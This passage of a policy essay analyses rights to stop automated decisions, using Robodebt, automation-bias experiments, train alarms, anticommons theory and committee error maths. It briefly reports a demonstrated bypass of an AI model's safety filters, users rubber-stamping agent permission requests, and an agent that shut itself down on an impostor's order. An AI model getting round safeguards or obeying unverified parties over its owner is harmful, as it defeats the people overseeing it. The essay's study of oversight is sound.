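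Even so, the courts were a slow and unreliable remedy. By the time the scheme ended, the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. A minister later counted 433,000 victims, according to The New Daily, but that figure includes people who received a demand and had not paid. The government cancelled the debts and repaid the money, but it could not repair every loss. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the government pursued them under the scheme, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths.

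The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the benefits agency generally hold off recovering a debt while someone disputes it or a reviewer examines it. It also asked the government to consider a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions, but did not recommend giving that body the power to suspend them. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle. Better monitoring would have helped with Robodebt, but the bigger problem was that many people who knew what was happening could do nothing about it.

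### Stops that people leave unused

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, each with a different level of support. Advisers could change the classification, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in 0.58% of cases.

The low override rate seems unlikely to mean that the software was usually right, because the system relied on crude information such as age, education and work history. TechDispatch reports that advisers had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Advisers whose managers prohibited overrides had no real stop right, so the 0.58% figure combines people who chose not to act with people who were not allowed to.

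Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, in Somerville near Boston, and the steps caught his shirt and tightened it around his throat. Riders were allowed to press the marked stop button beside them, but Perez recounts that they passed him for more than twenty minutes without doing so. Most used the staircase next to the escalator. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on, and nobody called for help until about twenty minutes had passed. An employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

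Pressing the button would have cost the riders nothing. Some may not have noticed it, or may have thought McCluskey was drunk or asleep. But the case is unusual. Perez cites a study of surveillance footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The death shows that a right which belongs to everyone can go unused, but it can't show how often that happens. (A later section asks whether adding holders makes each of them less willing to act.)

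Airline pilots provide better evidence because they face the same decision many times. An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high when it reaches a set height above the runway. Airline rules usually require a go-around in that case, meaning the crew abandons the landing and climbs away to try again. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, found in its *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) that 3% to 4% of approaches were unstable and that crews went around in only about 3% of those. At those rates, about 35 of every 1,000 approaches should end in a go-around for this reason, but only about one does.

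Pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable approach and go around, but 97% of the time they continue, even though they have almost everything a person needs to use a stop right. They have the authority and the controls, they can see their speed and height, and their own lives are at stake. The most likely explanation is that nearly all unstable approaches end in a safe landing. A pilot who continues is on time and has no report to write, and after a few years the rule may seem too strict. It is hard to believe that crews should ignore the rule this often, although go-arounds carry some risk too and the right number might be lower than the rules imply. If pilots so rarely follow the rule, a benefits agency should not expect a busy caseworker to use a stop right simply because it appears in her job description.

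### Experiments with wrong advice

If researchers know which advice is bad, an experiment can show whether people reject it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. One group's suggestions were correct, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three cases. The group with correct suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and the other scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

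All the doctors had already taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, so training did not solve the problem. The trial was small and used written cases. With a real patient, doctors might be more careful, or less careful because they would have more patients waiting and no reason to suspect a test.

Experience seems to help people resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Explanations can make things worse. In a 2021 experiment described in TechDispatch, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and they chose less accurately when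 wrong recommendations came with short, easily understood explanations.

Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals to make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated by gender as one that did not. Such discrimination is particularly hard to catch because each recommendation may look reasonable by itself, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many of them. The claimant's duplicate wage entry is easier to check, as long as somebody opens her file.

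### Permission requests

An AI agent may ask its user for permission before it deletes a file or runs a command, but users can get so used to these requests that they approve them without reading them. This is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests.

If nearly all the requests were harmless, a careful user would approve nearly all of them, so the 93% figure doesn't prove that users had stopped paying attention. The share of harmful requests that users approve would be more informative, and a company could estimate it by inserting fake harmful requests.

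Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let the coding agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have stopped approving every step and instead watched and stepped in when needed. Many interruptions were probably meant to correct the agent's approach rather than to prevent harm, and the data come from Anthropic, which sells the agent. Watching also works only when an action is slow enough to interrupt, so a user who grants blanket permission has no chance to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

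### Why holders don't act

TechDispatch adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a means of intervening, relevant information, real freedom to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning she is trying to prevent harm. People who meet the first two conditions often don't meet the other two, for ordinary reasons.

People who have the power to stop an action may not use it because they defer to the system. A caseworker who knows that the software compares millions of records may assume that it has detected something she hasn't. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that organisations install automatic systems because they do a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the systems are doing it well. If the system is right 96 times out of 100, trusting it is sensible most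 of the time. The mistake is to trust it just as much when a claimant has just telephoned with evidence that the record is wrong.

Heavy workloads make this worse, because looking for contrary evidence takes longer than accepting an answer. Social media moderators, for example, may have only seconds to assess a post that software has flagged. Performance targets can have the same effect. Robodebt staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but management rewarded them for the number they issued, and many processed notices without properly reviewing them.

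Fear for one's career can deter even a holder who suspects an error. Suppose a caseworker thinks the chance that a termination is wrong is q. If she holds a correct termination, she suffers a penalty F, perhaps a reprimand for missing her targets. If she lets a wrong one through, she suffers a penalty M. A caseworker who considers only her own interests will place a hold when

q × M > (1 − q) × F, which means q > F / (F + M)

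If managers punish a false stop four times as heavily as a missed one, a reviewer will stop an action only when she is more than 80% sure it is an error. With the figures from the earlier example (a loss of 5,000, a review that catches half of the errors and a cost of 60), a hold is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 2.4%. Between 2.4% and 80%, she fails to act when she should. If the penalty for a false stop were only a ninth of the penalty for a missed one, her threshold would drop to 10%.

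Real caseworkers also care about claimants, and some would risk a reprimand to protect one. But the model explains why telling staff to be more vigilant achieves little. Not punishing reasonable stops that turn out to be mistaken would be better. But if false stops had no downside at all for the caseworker, she might hold almost everything.

An organisation can also have too little reason to fix these problems, because somebody else takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where an operator is blamed for a system they barely control. The operator protects the technology by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

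In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone, and that Uber had done too little to make sure its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, but charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly at fault, but Uber had asked her to watch a machine that hardly ever needs help and react within seconds when it does, which people do badly.

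Expecting blame doesn't necessarily make the people who can stop a decision more careful. A caseworker who expects to be blamed whatever happens may follow the software, because "the system recommended it" is easier to defend than her own judgement. Her managers can then point to her signature and leave the software unchanged.

### Ben Green's argument

Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues as follows:

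1. These policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors and biases.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't do this.
3. The policies therefore give little protection.
4. They nevertheless let governments present faulty or controversial algorithms as safe, and let vendors and agencies shift responsibility to front-line staff.

Green concludes that oversight should shift from individuals to institutions. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the use is appropriate and that evidence supports its plan for human oversight, and the public should then be able to review and approve its case.

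The experiments above support his second step, at least for people who have to spot bad recommendations in a stream of them. His argument is a serious problem for any stop right that depends on one watchful employee. If an agency's only safeguard is a caseworker who looks at 200 terminations a day and can hold any of them, the agency will probably miss most of the errors and may still claim that a human checked every case.

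The argument is much weaker against stop rights that start from someone else's knowledge. A claimant who knows she held only one job doesn't have to detect an error in the software's output. A reviewer who receives her complaint can concentrate on a single question and ask for payroll records. Tribunal members in the Robodebt cases did roughly this. When they ruled on averaging, they rejected it about 79% of the time. As in *Mathews*, the people who appealed probably had the stronger cases, but the figure shows that people can reject a machine's answer when they have a specific dispute, evidence from both sides and no targets to meet.

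Robodebt also exposes a weakness in Green's remedy. A Cabinet committee reviewed and approved the scheme in advance, but the proposal concealed the method. The method would have been harder to conceal in a public review, because welfare advisers and lawyers would probably have asked how the department calculated debts. Still, advance approval can't stop errors that appear only after a system is running.

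His point about legitimacy applies to every kind of stop right, including the claimant's. A government could defend bad software by pointing to a hold that hardly anyone knows about or dares to use. The best answer is to apply his demand for evidence to the stop right. An agency could create fictitious claimants with known errors in their records, mix them with real cases, and publish how many of the wrong terminations somebody stopped before the payment date. If people stopped only 5 out of 100, the agency shouldn't be allowed to count the stop right as a safeguard.

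## When too many people can stop an action

The agency could score almost perfectly on that test by letting anyone stop any termination. A neighbour or a journalist could then keep the claimant's payments going. But they could also stop correct terminations, and if anyone could stop payments too, someone with a grudge could cut off the money she lives on.

Generous stop rights can do harm in four ways. In a deadlock, several parties can each block an action, and it never happens even though nearly everyone would benefit. A false stop halts a sound action, because the person who ordered it made an honest mistake or because the order is broader than its reason justifies. In deliberate abuse, someone orders a stop for private advantage, spite or fun. Finally, even a stop ordered for a good reason can do damage if the running system was keeping something safe.

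Only deadlock requires several holders. One careless or malicious holder can cause any of the other harms, though each extra holder adds another chance of them. (The next section works out how error rates change with the number of holders.)

### Deadlock

In the 1990s many Moscow storefronts stood empty while the kiosks on the pavement outside were full of goods. The legal scholar Michael Heller explained in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998) that anyone who wanted to open a shop in one of the empty buildings needed the agreement of several agencies, and any of them could refuse. In an anticommons, several owners can each keep everyone else from using a resource, so people use it too little. It is the opposite of a commons, such as an open fishing ground, which many people overuse because none of them may keep the others out.

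Buchanan and Yoon (2000) turned this into an economic model in *Symmetric Tragedies*. A village has a convenient parking lot, and there is plenty of free parking a mile away. To use the lot, a driver needs a green permit from one person and a red permit from another, and each sets her own price.

In an invented example, a space is worth 12 − 0.1Q to each driver when Q cars are in the lot. At 120 cars, the lot is so crowded that it is no better than the distant one. A single owner would earn most by charging 6, which brings in 60 cars and 360 in income. Two permit sellers could together earn the same by charging 3 each, for 180 each. But if the green seller raises her price to 4, only 50 cars come. Her income rises by 20 to 200, while the red seller's falls by 30 to 150. The red seller has the same incentive to raise the price, so they end up charging 4 each.

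| Permit sellers | Price of each permit | Total price | Cars | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 60 | 360 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 40 | 320 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 110 |

In general, n sellers let in 120/(n + 1) cars, so the lot gets emptier as sellers are added. Two people who can use the lot but not exclude each other would put 80 cars in it and also earn 320 between them, so the loss is exactly as large as with two people who can exclude.

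Buchanan and Yoon suggest that the same thing happens when a project needs permits from several public bodies. Their example is a planned resort in Sardinia that needed separate approval from tourism, hotel and wildlife agencies. They acknowledge that officials differ from permit sellers. An official may be allowed to refuse only for a good reason, and she usually can't keep the fee. But she may reject any compromise if she opposes the project on principle, whereas a seller wants some cars to come.

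Another assumption of the model is that the parking lot is worth using. Stop rights exist because some actions are harmful, so completing fewer actions isn't necessarily a loss. Buchanan and Yoon concede this about environmental agencies, which they think have prevented some bad developments as well as good ones.

The model doesn't fit temporary holds well. In the model, a car can't enter the lot until both sellers agree, whereas an action that people can only put on hold goes ahead if nobody objects. A hold also ends, so the worst result is usually a delay.

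But badly written rules can turn holds into something close to vetoes. Five offices that can each hold a decision for 28 days, one after another, can delay it for 140 days unless they share a single 28-day limit. If every office that placed a hold must agree to lift it, any one of them can block the action for good, so a single reviewer should decide whether to lift it. Even a short hold works as a veto if it lasts past the action's deadline, as it could with a grant application due on Friday. Much like a permit seller, a neighbour who could hold building work for a month might ask the builder for money to withdraw her objection, which is a good reason to forbid such payments. The anticommons is a strong argument against giving many parties a veto or a right of prior approval, but only a weak one against short holds that one reviewer can end.

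### Halts wider than their reason

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released an AI model called Claude Fable 5 to the public. Perez explains that it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use. Fable had filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later the US Commerce Department issued the order, mentioned earlier, that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

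The government did not publish the order. According to Perez, its stated reason was that someone had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards. There is a reasonable case for acting on that, because a way past the filters might give the general public abilities that Anthropic had reserved for a small group. The company could restore access later, but nobody could undo an attack that a user had carried out with the model's help.

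According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration had uncovered a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic knew of no resulting harm. It argued that no company can yet prevent every such bypass, so the same standard would stop nearly all new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and open legal process based on technical facts.

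Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which was losing the use of its newest product and had a strong incentive to play down the danger. Outsiders can't tell whether the bypass was serious, but the scope of the halt is easier to judge. The order was about foreigners but cut off Americans too, and nationality had little to do with the stated danger, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass.

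The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos in late June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass. If the danger was real, a broad halt may have been the only quick option, because the narrower remedy took time to build. But Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and a company can't fix a problem quickly if it has to guess what the problem is.

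One response is to make narrower orders possible. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would have let Americans keep access, but only by making everyone prove their citizenship. Officials would usually do better to ask what a company can already restrict separately, such as particular accounts or kinds of request, and to write the order in those terms.

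The US government had faced a similar problem in 2010. On 20 April an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and started an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On 28 May the Interior Department suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, including work on 33 wells that already had permits. Companies that served the rigs sued, and on 22 June a federal district court in Louisiana blocked the moratorium in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010).

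The judge was particularly troubled by how the moratorium had grown. The department claimed in its report that experts had reviewed its recommendations. But the draft they reviewed proposed a halt only for exploratory wells more than 1,000 feet deep, while the final order applied from 500 feet. Eight of the experts publicly rejected the blanket moratorium. The report didn't explain why a halt was necessary or how long the new safety measures would take. According to Perez, the court also faulted the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed.

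Environmental lawyers thought the judge had missed the point of an emergency measure. In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, the attorney David Guest compared the moratorium to grounding airliners after a crash until investigators find the cause. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) argued that the judge barely considered Congress's intent that officials suspend drilling when the environment is in danger.

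Guest's comparison is good, but it doesn't settle the matter. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, days after the second crash, it also acted before anyone had established the cause. But those aircraft shared a design, so a fault in one was evidence about all of them. The drilling rigs belonged to about twenty companies and worked at different depths. They may still have shared an undiscovered weakness, which would justify a short halt while inspectors looked for it. But the department didn't adequately explain why every rig had to stop for six months.

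Winning in court didn't get the companies back to work. The department withdrew its order in July and issued another with much the same effect. The district court treated this as contempt and awarded the companies more than $500,000 in legal fees, but an appeals court reversed that in 2013 because the original ruling had covered only the first order. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf, deepwater permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, although the spill itself may have caused some of this. A benefits agency could wear people down the same way by replacing each cancelled hold with a new one. A second hold on the same action should therefore require new evidence.

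### Pranks and impostors

Passengers have been able to stop British trains for well over a century, and some of them do it for bad reasons. The local newspaper the Gazette (2019) reported that passengers of one operator, Greater Anglia, set off emergency alarms without reason 219 times in 2018. This caused about 4,100 minutes of delay, or 19 minutes each time. Some of them had slept through their stop, and one forced the doors open and climbed down onto the track. Holden (2019), in *Warning from Greater Anglia about emergency cord pulling*, explains why a single pull takes so long to sort out. The brakes come on at once, and the driver has to walk back through the train to find the alarm and reset it. (A later section describes alarms that leave the driver more choice.)

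This nuisance is surprisingly small, given that every passenger has the right to set off an alarm. Passengers across all operators set off more than 8,500 alarms in the year to August 2019, according to BBC News' *Train emergency alarm delays rise as more passengers call for help*. People made about 1.8 billion rail journeys a year at that time, so there was roughly one alarm, justified or not, for every 210,000 journeys.

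It is also hard to tell which alarms are abuse. South Western Railway counted 176 incorrect activations in six months. One of these passengers was worried about an unattended bag, according to We Are South Devon's *Incorrect use of customer alarms caused over 30 hours of rail delays*, and another felt anxious, The Guildford Dragon reported. They may have used the wrong channel, but they weren't playing a prank. Sam Jennings, who uses a wheelchair, told the BBC that staff often failed to bring the ramp she needed to leave the train. A director of the operator Southern said Jennings would have been justified in using the alarm, and that the company generally trusted passengers' judgement.

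Emergency handles on trains are only a partial guide to automated decisions. A prankster has to be on board, probably in front of witnesses, and the handle directly stops only one train, though others may have to wait behind it. Online, one person could object to thousands of decisions in an afternoon, and an AI agent could write a plausible reason for each. The number of actions each person can stop may therefore matter more than the number of people who can stop one. If each claimant can pause only the termination of her own benefit, an agency can give a million people that power without letting any one of them stop all its work.

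Some stop orders come from people who have no right to give them. In Perez's account, a stranger got an agent to shut itself down by posing as its owner. Giving fewer people the right to stop the agent wouldn't have helped, because the agent didn't check whether the stranger had that right.

Criminals can also attack the equipment that carries out a stop. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state in an emergency. The software had exposed the attack by accidentally shutting the plant down. An attacker who controls such equipment could cause a needless stop or, more dangerously, prevent a necessary one.

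### When the halt does the damage

Even a stop that everyone agrees on can be dangerous if it is too abrupt. A chemical plant may hold material under pressure, at high temperature or in the middle of a reaction. If someone cuts the power or closes a valve, the reaction may run out of control or the plant may release toxic gas. Operators therefore follow written procedures to shut it down in a fixed order. Perez describes several layers of protection. Operators respond to an alarm first, and if that fails, an automatic system takes over. Relief valves and physical barriers come after that.

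Under American law, a court that halts work because of an imminent danger must let people carry out the shutdown in a safe and orderly way. Technical standards for machinery distinguish an immediate cut of power from a controlled stop, which cuts the power only once the machine has stopped. The order that grounded the 737 MAX let aircraft already in the air fly on to their next planned landing.

A halt can also remove a protection that nobody was thinking about. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* gives an example. On the evening of 5 July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stopped for the night on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a compressor that ran only while a locomotive was running.

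Later that night the running locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut the engine's fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed, and put the fire out. They and a track foreman, who had no background in operating locomotives, discussed the train's condition with the traffic controller and then left. The air slowly leaked out of the brakes, and just before one in the morning the train began to roll towards the town of Lac-Mégantic, about seven miles away, where it derailed. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

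The firefighters were right to shut down a burning engine, but nobody at the scene seems to have realised that the engine was helping to hold the train in place. The shutdown was one of many causes of the accident. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Investigation findings in the July 2013 rail accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec* (2014) lists 18 findings on causes and contributing factors, including the poor condition of the locomotive. Regulators in Canada and the United States responded with new rules for securing stopped trains.

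Stopping an AI agent partway through a task can cause similar trouble. Suppose the agency's agent is moving the claimant from an old benefit to a new one. It has to end the old award, create the new one and schedule the first payment. If a caseworker stops it after the first step, the claimant has no benefit, and nobody will notice until she complains unless somebody checks the unfinished work. The caseworker may have had a good reason to stop the agent, such as a mistake in another person's file.

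The agency could reduce this risk by having the agent create the new award before it ends the old one. If a halt came at a bad time, the claimant might then be paid twice, which is much easier to correct than a missed payment. The agency could also offer both a controlled stop, which would let the agent finish or reverse its current case, and an immediate stop for emergencies in which the agent's next step might be the harmful one. In both cases, someone should be responsible for checking what the agent left unfinished.

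Halting a widely used model can also harm people who had no part in the danger. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026), Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a sudden shutdown could disrupt every business process built on the model. Another security executive tells ITPro that small companies are most at risk because they are more likely to depend on a single model. Both men sell security products, but the June withdrawal showed that a model can become unavailable within hours. The kill-switch bills in Congress would make shutdown orders easier to give, so agencies and companies that rely on a model need another way to do their essential work.

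### Deterring abuse without deterring honest use

Hiding the stop control is the crudest way to prevent abuse. Washington's transit authority used to avoid drawing attention to its escalators' stop buttons for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them. After Steven McCluskey's death, Boston's authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the escalator that had trapped McCluskey trapped another person in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes, whereas McCluskey had lain there for more than twenty. A single rescue is only weak evidence that the campaign worked.

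Penalties are the traditional way to discourage misuse. In 1933 the alarm handles on London's underground trains carried a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use, and the maximum fine on British trains is now £1,000. The East Anglian Daily Times reported 89 alarms on Greater Anglia trains between 1 April and 4 September 2021, most of which the company classed as malicious. That is about 207 a year, close to the 2018 figure, even though fewer people were travelling because of the pandemic. The fines haven't stopped the pranks, but nobody knows how many more there would be without them.

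The wording of the offence matters more for honest people than the size of the fine. London's railway byelaws punish someone who sets off an alarm "without reasonable cause", so a passenger who mistakes steam for smoke should be safe. If the agency instead fined claimants £1,000 for every failed objection, a claimant who was 80% sure her wage record was wrong would face an expected penalty of £200. If she had no savings, she might not dare to object. Penalising only people who knew their objection was false would catch fewer cheats, because knowledge is hard to prove, but she would have little to fear.

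Identity checks stop impostors, but they also slow down everyone else, so how strict they should be depends on what an impostor could do. If an impostor posing as the claimant asked the agency to hold the termination of her benefit, the hold would mostly help her. The agency could therefore place it immediately and confirm the requester's identity by the next day, letting the hold lapse if it can't. But a hold on a payment to her could leave her without rent, so the agency should check identity before placing one. It should also check before obeying any order that goes beyond a pause, such as an order to delete files or transfer control of an agent, because nobody needs those powers to stop an action.

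In an emergency, people should be able to stop an action first and explain why afterwards, roughly as British banks do when they delay a suspicious payment. The claimant could place a hold by telephone and send her payslips later.

Public authorities should have to explain themselves sooner and in more detail than a claimant, because they have lawyers and technical staff and their orders can affect millions of people. An authority should state the danger, why its order needs to cover everyone it does, and what would end the order. If some of the evidence is secret, the authority could show it to a judge. The Interior Department would have struggled to write such an explanation for its 500-foot limit, and might have kept to the narrower halt its experts had supported.

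## One holder, any holder or all of them

If an agency gives several people the right to stop a termination, it also has to decide how many of them must object. Suppose a caseworker, a welfare adviser and a reviewer from another office all see the claimant's file before the first of the month. The agency could place a hold as soon as any one of them objects, or it could require two or all three to object.

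Letting any one of the three holders stop a termination catches the most mistakes but also delays the most correct terminations. Requiring all three to agree to stop it catches the fewest mistakes and delays the fewest correct terminations. How much the rules differ depends on how often the holders are wrong and whether they tend to be wrong about the same cases.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

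*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) studies how organisations choose projects when everyone who assesses them makes mistakes. In its hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower office approves it and then a higher office does too. In its polyarchy, two firms judge separately, and either can take up a project that the other has turned down.

If each of two assessors approves a given project with probability p, the hierarchy, which needs both approvals, accepts it with probability p × p. The polyarchy accepts it with probability p + (1 − p) × p, because the second assessor can approve a project that the first rejected. The polyarchy's probability is higher by 2p(1 − p) whether the project is good or bad, so it accepts more bad projects and the hierarchy rejects more good ones.

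If any one holder can stop an action, it goes ahead only if all of them accept it. This rule therefore creates a hierarchy, even if the holders are equals who have never met. If all of them must object to stop the action, one holder's acceptance lets it through, so that rule creates a polyarchy. Sah and Stiglitz point out this equivalence but add that a veto requires more communication. A firm that dislikes a project can leave it for another firm, whereas someone who vetoes a project has to tell the others. For example, the welfare adviser's objection has no effect unless it reaches the payments office.

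The rules give different results only when the holders disagree about a termination, so the agency should ask whether disputed terminations are, on average, worth carrying out.

### Counting the errors

Suppose any one of three holders can stop an action, and each independently objects to 50% of wrong actions and 5% of sound ones. The probability that none of them objects to a wrong action is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, so together they stop 87.5% of wrong actions. For a sound action, that probability is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 85.7%, so they also stop 14.3% of sound actions.

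Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give a general formula for a committee that needs a set number of votes. They apply it to approvals, but it works equally well for objections. If each of n holders objects with probability q, the chance that at least k of them object is

the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. For two out of three, this gives 3 × 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5³ = 50% of wrong actions and 0.7% of sound ones.

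These percentages can mislead because most actions are sound. If 1% of actions are wrong, there are 99 sound actions for every wrong one.

| Rule | Wrong actions halted | Sound actions halted | Out of 1,000 wrong | Out of 99,000 sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 50% | 5% | 500 | 4,950 |
| Any one of three | 87.5% | 14.3% | 875 | 14,120 |
| Two of three | 50% | 0.7% | 500 | 718 |
| All three | 12.5% | 0.01% | 125 | 12 |

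The any-one rule halts about 16 sound actions for each wrong one, so it is better than having no stop right only if a false stop does less than about a sixteenth of the harm that a correct stop prevents. Compared with the two-of-three rule, which the agency could also use, it halts another 375 wrong actions and another 13,402 sound ones, or about 36 sound actions for each wrong one. It is therefore better than two-of-three only if a false stop does less than about a thirty-sixth of the harm that a correct stop prevents.

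The invented figures from the hold rule (a cost of 60 per hold and a review that catches half of the errors) show how much this matters. The table leaves out the three holders' cost of reading the files.

| Rule | Net benefit if each loss is 2,000 | Net benefit if each loss is 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 173,000 | 923,000 |
| Any one of three | −25,000 | 1,288,000 |
| Two of three | 427,000 | 1,177,000 |
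| All three | 117,000 | 304,000 |

The any-one rule is slightly worse than doing nothing when the loss is 2,000, but it is the best of the four when the loss is 5,000. The two-of-three rule is close to the best in both columns. It beats a single holder in both because it catches as many errors with far fewer false stops.

### Adding more holders

Sah and Stiglitz found that as a committee grows, the best number of approvals to require rises, but by less than one for each new member. The best number of objections to require for stopping a decision therefore rises too. An agency that keeps adding holders should eventually drop the rule that any one of them can stop a decision.

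In the example with three holders, a termination that draws exactly one objection has a 2.7% chance of being wrong. That is just above the 2.4% at which a hold is worth its cost when the loss is 5,000, so one objection is enough to justify a hold. With five holders, a termination that draws one objection has only a 0.8% chance of being wrong, because four other people looked at the file and saw nothing wrong. In that case, the agency should wait for a second objection before holding the termination.

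This reasoning treats silence as evidence, which is fair only if the silent holders have read the file. If four caseworkers did not object to the termination because they were busy, their silence is not evidence about the wage record. An agency that wants to count objections should know which holders have read the file.

Enough independent holders could prevent almost all mistakes. If 25 people judged each action and any six objections were enough to stop it, they would stop 99.8% of wrong actions and about 0.1% of sound ones. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) makes the general point that enough fallible people, suitably arranged, can reach perfect decisions as long as each does better than chance. In practice, the cost of using so many people makes this difficult.

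The number of readings depends partly on the order in which people read. If any one of three holders can stop a termination, reading ends at the first objection, but most terminations draw no objection, so 100,000 terminations still require about 284,000 readings. If two of the three must object, about 210,000 readings are needed, provided the third person reads only when the first two disagree. If all three must object, reading ends at the first acceptance, and about 106,000 readings are enough.

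If each reading costs 5, the any-one rule costs 1.42 million in staff time, which is more than its total benefit in the table. The best choice is then a single holder, with a net benefit of 423,000 when each loss is 5,000. This is a strong argument against paying three officials to read everything, but a much weaker one against giving the claimant a stop right, because she reads only her own letter and the agency doesn't pay her to do it.

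### Holders who make the same mistakes

All these figures assume that holders make mistakes independently, as Sah and Stiglitz also assume in a footnote. If three caseworkers see the same screen and always reach the same conclusion, they are equivalent to one caseworker. The any-one rule then catches 50% of wrong terminations, and the two-of-three rule halts 4,950 sound terminations instead of 718.

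People who share information usually agree in some cases and differ in others. Suppose 40% of wrong terminations can't be seen on the agency's screen, and each caseworker spots five-sixths of the rest. One caseworker then catches 50% of all errors. Three caseworkers who judge the visible cases independently catch 59.7% between them, and even a hundred can't catch more than 60%.

Now suppose the agency has one caseworker and lets the claimant object too. If claimants also object to half of wrong terminations, and their objections don't depend on what the screen shows, the two together catch 75% of wrong terminations. If each also objects to 5% of correct terminations, they halt fewer than 10% of those, compared with up to 14.3% for three caseworkers. The claimant knows about her own jobs, and adding more caseworkers who look at the same screen would not provide that information.

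A shared employer can have the same effect as a shared screen, because the fear of a reprimand makes every caseworker more reluctant to object in doubtful cases. Hiring more caseworkers adds people with the same reason to stay quiet. An adviser whom the agency can't dismiss might object in those cases, so adding her may be more useful than adding another caseworker, even if she is wrong more often.

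This is the formal argument for choosing holders with different information and loyalties. But independent holders can still be bad at the job. Someone who objects at random to 5% of all decisions adds 50 correct stops and 4,950 false ones, minus any that other holders have already stopped.

Holders may also change their behaviour when the rule changes. Sah and Stiglitz let assessors in their model choose how strict to be, and found that those in a hierarchy, who each know that the other also checks, approve more readily than those in a polyarchy. Approving more readily is the best policy in their model, so it isn't a sign of laziness.

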